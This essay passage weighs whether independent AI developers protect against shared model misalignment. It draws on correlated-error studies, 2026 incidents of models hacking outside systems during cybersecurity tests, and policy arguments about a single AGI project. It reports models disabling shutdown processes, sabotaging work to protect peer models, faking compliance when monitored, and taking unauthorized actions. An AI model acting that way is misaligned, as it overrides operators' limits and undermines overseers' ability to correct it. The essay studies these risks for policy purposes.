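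Suppose each developer's model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that three models are all misaligned is 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the failures always coincide, that chance is 10 percent, and the second and third developers add no protection.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The middle column below uses the fighter-engine example's assumption that 2 percentage points of each risk are shared, perhaps because all the developers use the same flawed training method.

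| Number of developers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2-point shared cause | All fail, if failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 10% |

If the models can all fail from a shared cause, adding a second developer removes most of the risk that adding developers can remove. A fourth or fifth provides almost no further protection, because the risk can't fall below 2 percent however many developers there are.

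### How often models make the same mistakes

Misalignment is hard to measure, so most of the evidence concerns ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

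Separate ownership made little difference to how similar models' mistakes were. On the HELM benchmark, two models from the same company matched on their mistakes only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models had the most similar mistakes. This is a problem for a government that wants several developers at the frontier, where the most accurate models are.

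Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. If $c_{obs}$ is the agreement between two models and $c_{exp}$ is the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy, their similarity is

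$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Similarity also makes one model worse at checking another. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family graded a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

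These comparisons depend on how often independent models would agree. A wrong answer may look right to anybody who doesn't know the correct one, so unrelated models might often choose it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo 2026) shows that findings of excessive agreement can change drastically with the baseline and with the models and questions compared. This is a fair objection to the 33 percent baseline, but a government that needs a backup cares mainly about how often two models fail together, whatever the reason.

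*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this directly by having models choose the better of two answers and calculating the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. Frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07.

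A weaker model might therefore be a more independent checker, but it also makes more mistakes of its own. If two models fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula to study 15 open-weight models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from each model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

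The next table applies the formula to two models that each have a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, assuming that misalignment is as strongly correlated as the errors in these studies.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Chance that both models fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent failures | 1.0% |
| 0.07 | A frontier and an open-weight model (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 1.6% |
| 0.26 | Open-weight models from different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 3.3% |
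| 0.42 | Frontier models from different providers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 4.8% |
| 1 | Failures that always coincide | 10.0% |

On these assumptions, a second frontier developer would roughly halve the risk instead of cutting it by nine-tenths. That is still a large benefit.

In forecasting, the overlap seems even greater. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o (now an old model), Claude and Gemini to predict the answers to 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. The table omits this figure because it measures the size and direction of errors rather than yes-or-no failures.

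### When every model fails at once

Correlations between pairs of models can't show how often a larger group will fail together. Suppose each of three models fails 10 percent of the time and each pair fails together 4 percent of the time. All three might fail together 4 percent of the time or never, and the correlations between pairs would be the same in both cases.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted the questions that every model got wrong. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2 percent. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, every model failed the same ten.

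Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the danger, because in a large group some model will usually guess correctly. But some of the mathematics problems may have been too hard for any model available in mid-2026. Failures on those problems would reflect limited ability, which newer models may overcome, and would be weak evidence of a common flaw.

A test based on missile defense separates the two kinds of failure more clearly. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote software to decide whether to launch an interceptor, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115 if the failures had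 been independent.

Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but agents often calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Agents running models from several companies made this mistake in three programming languages.

When Ron and colleagues then combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program had caused more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in a group could outvote it. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 test cases on average, close to the worst group's 419, so most of them were probably repeating a shared mistake. Voting worked well against a fault in one program but did nothing when two programs in the group shared it.

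*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found a partial benefit. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have brought, but less than 30 percent when all the programs came from the same model.

### Would models share misaligned aims?

Two models can make the same geometric mistake and still have different aims, so shared errors are only indirect evidence of shared misalignment. A better reason to expect it is that developers use similar methods to shape their models' aims. Most use some version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. If people often prefer answers that merely look good, several developers' models might learn to please people instead of being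 honest.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail. In one, a safe system performs worse and its developer won't accept the loss. In another, AI abilities suddenly jump beyond what a technique can handle. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many techniques would fail under the same conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often such failures would happen.

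They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The same logic gives a government a safety reason, besides the hope of new ideas, to support a smaller company with a different training method, even if its model is less capable. But the argument has a limit, because a much weaker model might be unable to check or replace a frontier model.

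There is also some evidence against relying on models to refuse to cooperate with one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In some tests, all of them misbehaved to protect another model without being told to, for example by disabling a shutdown process or deliberately introducing errors into their work. Models might behave differently in real use. But if they would also protect a competitor's model, buying from a second company would offer little protection against this behavior.

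### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI did so on July 21, and Anthropic reported three cases on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta followed on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The cause of this apparently shared failure could have been in the models or in the way the developers tested them.

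The test arrangements contributed. Anthropic explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected it to the internet. Claude was also running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Meta also blamed its evaluation partner, according to Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026). TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) identifies the partner as Irregular, a security firm. If several developers relied on the same testing company, an error there could affect them all, just as a strike at a shared supplier can affect two engine makers.

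But a faulty connection explains only how a model could reach an outside system, not why it did. Anthropic judged Claude's behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A configuration mistake also can't explain the unauthorized actions Claude Mythos 5 took in another case, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

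The most likely explanation is that similar tests exposed a similar tendency in several developers' models. The timing of the disclosures adds little evidence for this. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old test records and encouraged other developers to do the same, so the disclosures may have come close together because companies were searching at the same time.

### The case against more developers

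Adding developers whose models fail independently lowers the chance that every model is misaligned, but it raises the chance that at least one is. The first table does not show this increase. If three models each have an independent 10 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 27 percent (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10 percent for a single developer's model.

If the other models could detect and contain a misaligned one, the relevant figure is the 0.1 percent chance that all three fail. If a single misaligned model could cause a catastrophe before anyone reacted, the relevant figure is the 27 percent chance that at least one fails, and a government would do better to support fewer developers and supervise them closely. People who favor a single project often assume the second case, in which attack is easier than defense.

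Theft poses a similar problem, because a thief needs the weights of only one frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing their models. A government can probably protect one project better than five. But a single project would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract earlier and more serious attacks, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by the research organization Forethought. The paper finds the overall effect on security unclear.

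Competition can also make developers less careful. A developer that is six months ahead of its closest competitor can spend several months testing a new model without losing its lead. If the government pays the competitor to stay within one month, the leader has much less time for testing. Forethought points out that competition can improve safety too, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and some customers will pay for a safer product. A government could also make its support conditional on safety testing, though a developer with plenty of private money might turn the support down.

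Finally, a slowdown would be harder to coordinate among more developers. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them would do so is 73 percent with three developers and 53 percent with six. A single American project would avoid this problem at home but might prompt China to speed up its work, so Forethought is unsure whether merging the Western projects would reduce racing overall.

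### The case against one

Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. It calls this conclusion very uncertain.

A company with competitors has to sell access to its best models or lose customers. A single project could keep its best models for itself and the government. Fewer outside experts would also be able to notice misconduct, such as somebody secretly training the models to be loyal to one person. In the worst case, a small group could use its exclusive access to advanced AI to stage a coup and keep power permanently.

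A government could try to prevent this with rules. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether there should be a single project, proposes a board with legal authority to block the training of new models, protected channels for staff to object, and risk thresholds that would force a pause. Forethought replies that the leaders of a very powerful project might ignore such rules, whereas they couldn't make a competitor go away by ignoring it.

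A single project could also train several different models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a system that combines several hiring algorithms can do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately. A project with several models would have some protection against a fault in one of them. But its owner could still misuse them all, and one bad management decision could affect every model.

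Critics of Forethought's conclusion answer that concentrated human power matters only if people still control the AI. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is likely to escape human control may accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for fewer attempts to build frontier AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which danger is larger, and evidence on correlated errors can't settle that.

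Having several suppliers also doesn't always limit a government's power. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use, the Pentagon could turn to other developers. This protected the military against one company's refusal, but it also weakened that refusal as a check on the military. Having several developers would restrain a government that wanted to misuse AI only if every developer with a suitable model refused.

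### What engines and missiles can't show

The history of weapons buying is useful evidence about accidents, refusals to supply, and prices. Its lessons about shared suppliers apply to AI developers too, especially those that share data centers, chips or testing companies.

Unlike engines and missiles, however, AI models might cooperate with one another. One model might help another conceal a fault, which an F110 engine could not do for an F100. In the peer-preservation experiments, some models pretended to comply only when they expected to be monitored, whereas an inspector's presence does not change how a cracked turbine blade performs. A second engine also can't make the first one more dangerous, but a misaligned AI model might use another model's abilities to do something it could not do alone.

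Researchers cannot use any weapons program to estimate how often models from different developers would help each other do harm. They would have to give such models realistic opportunities to report, ignore or assist one another, including when the models have no reason to suspect a test.
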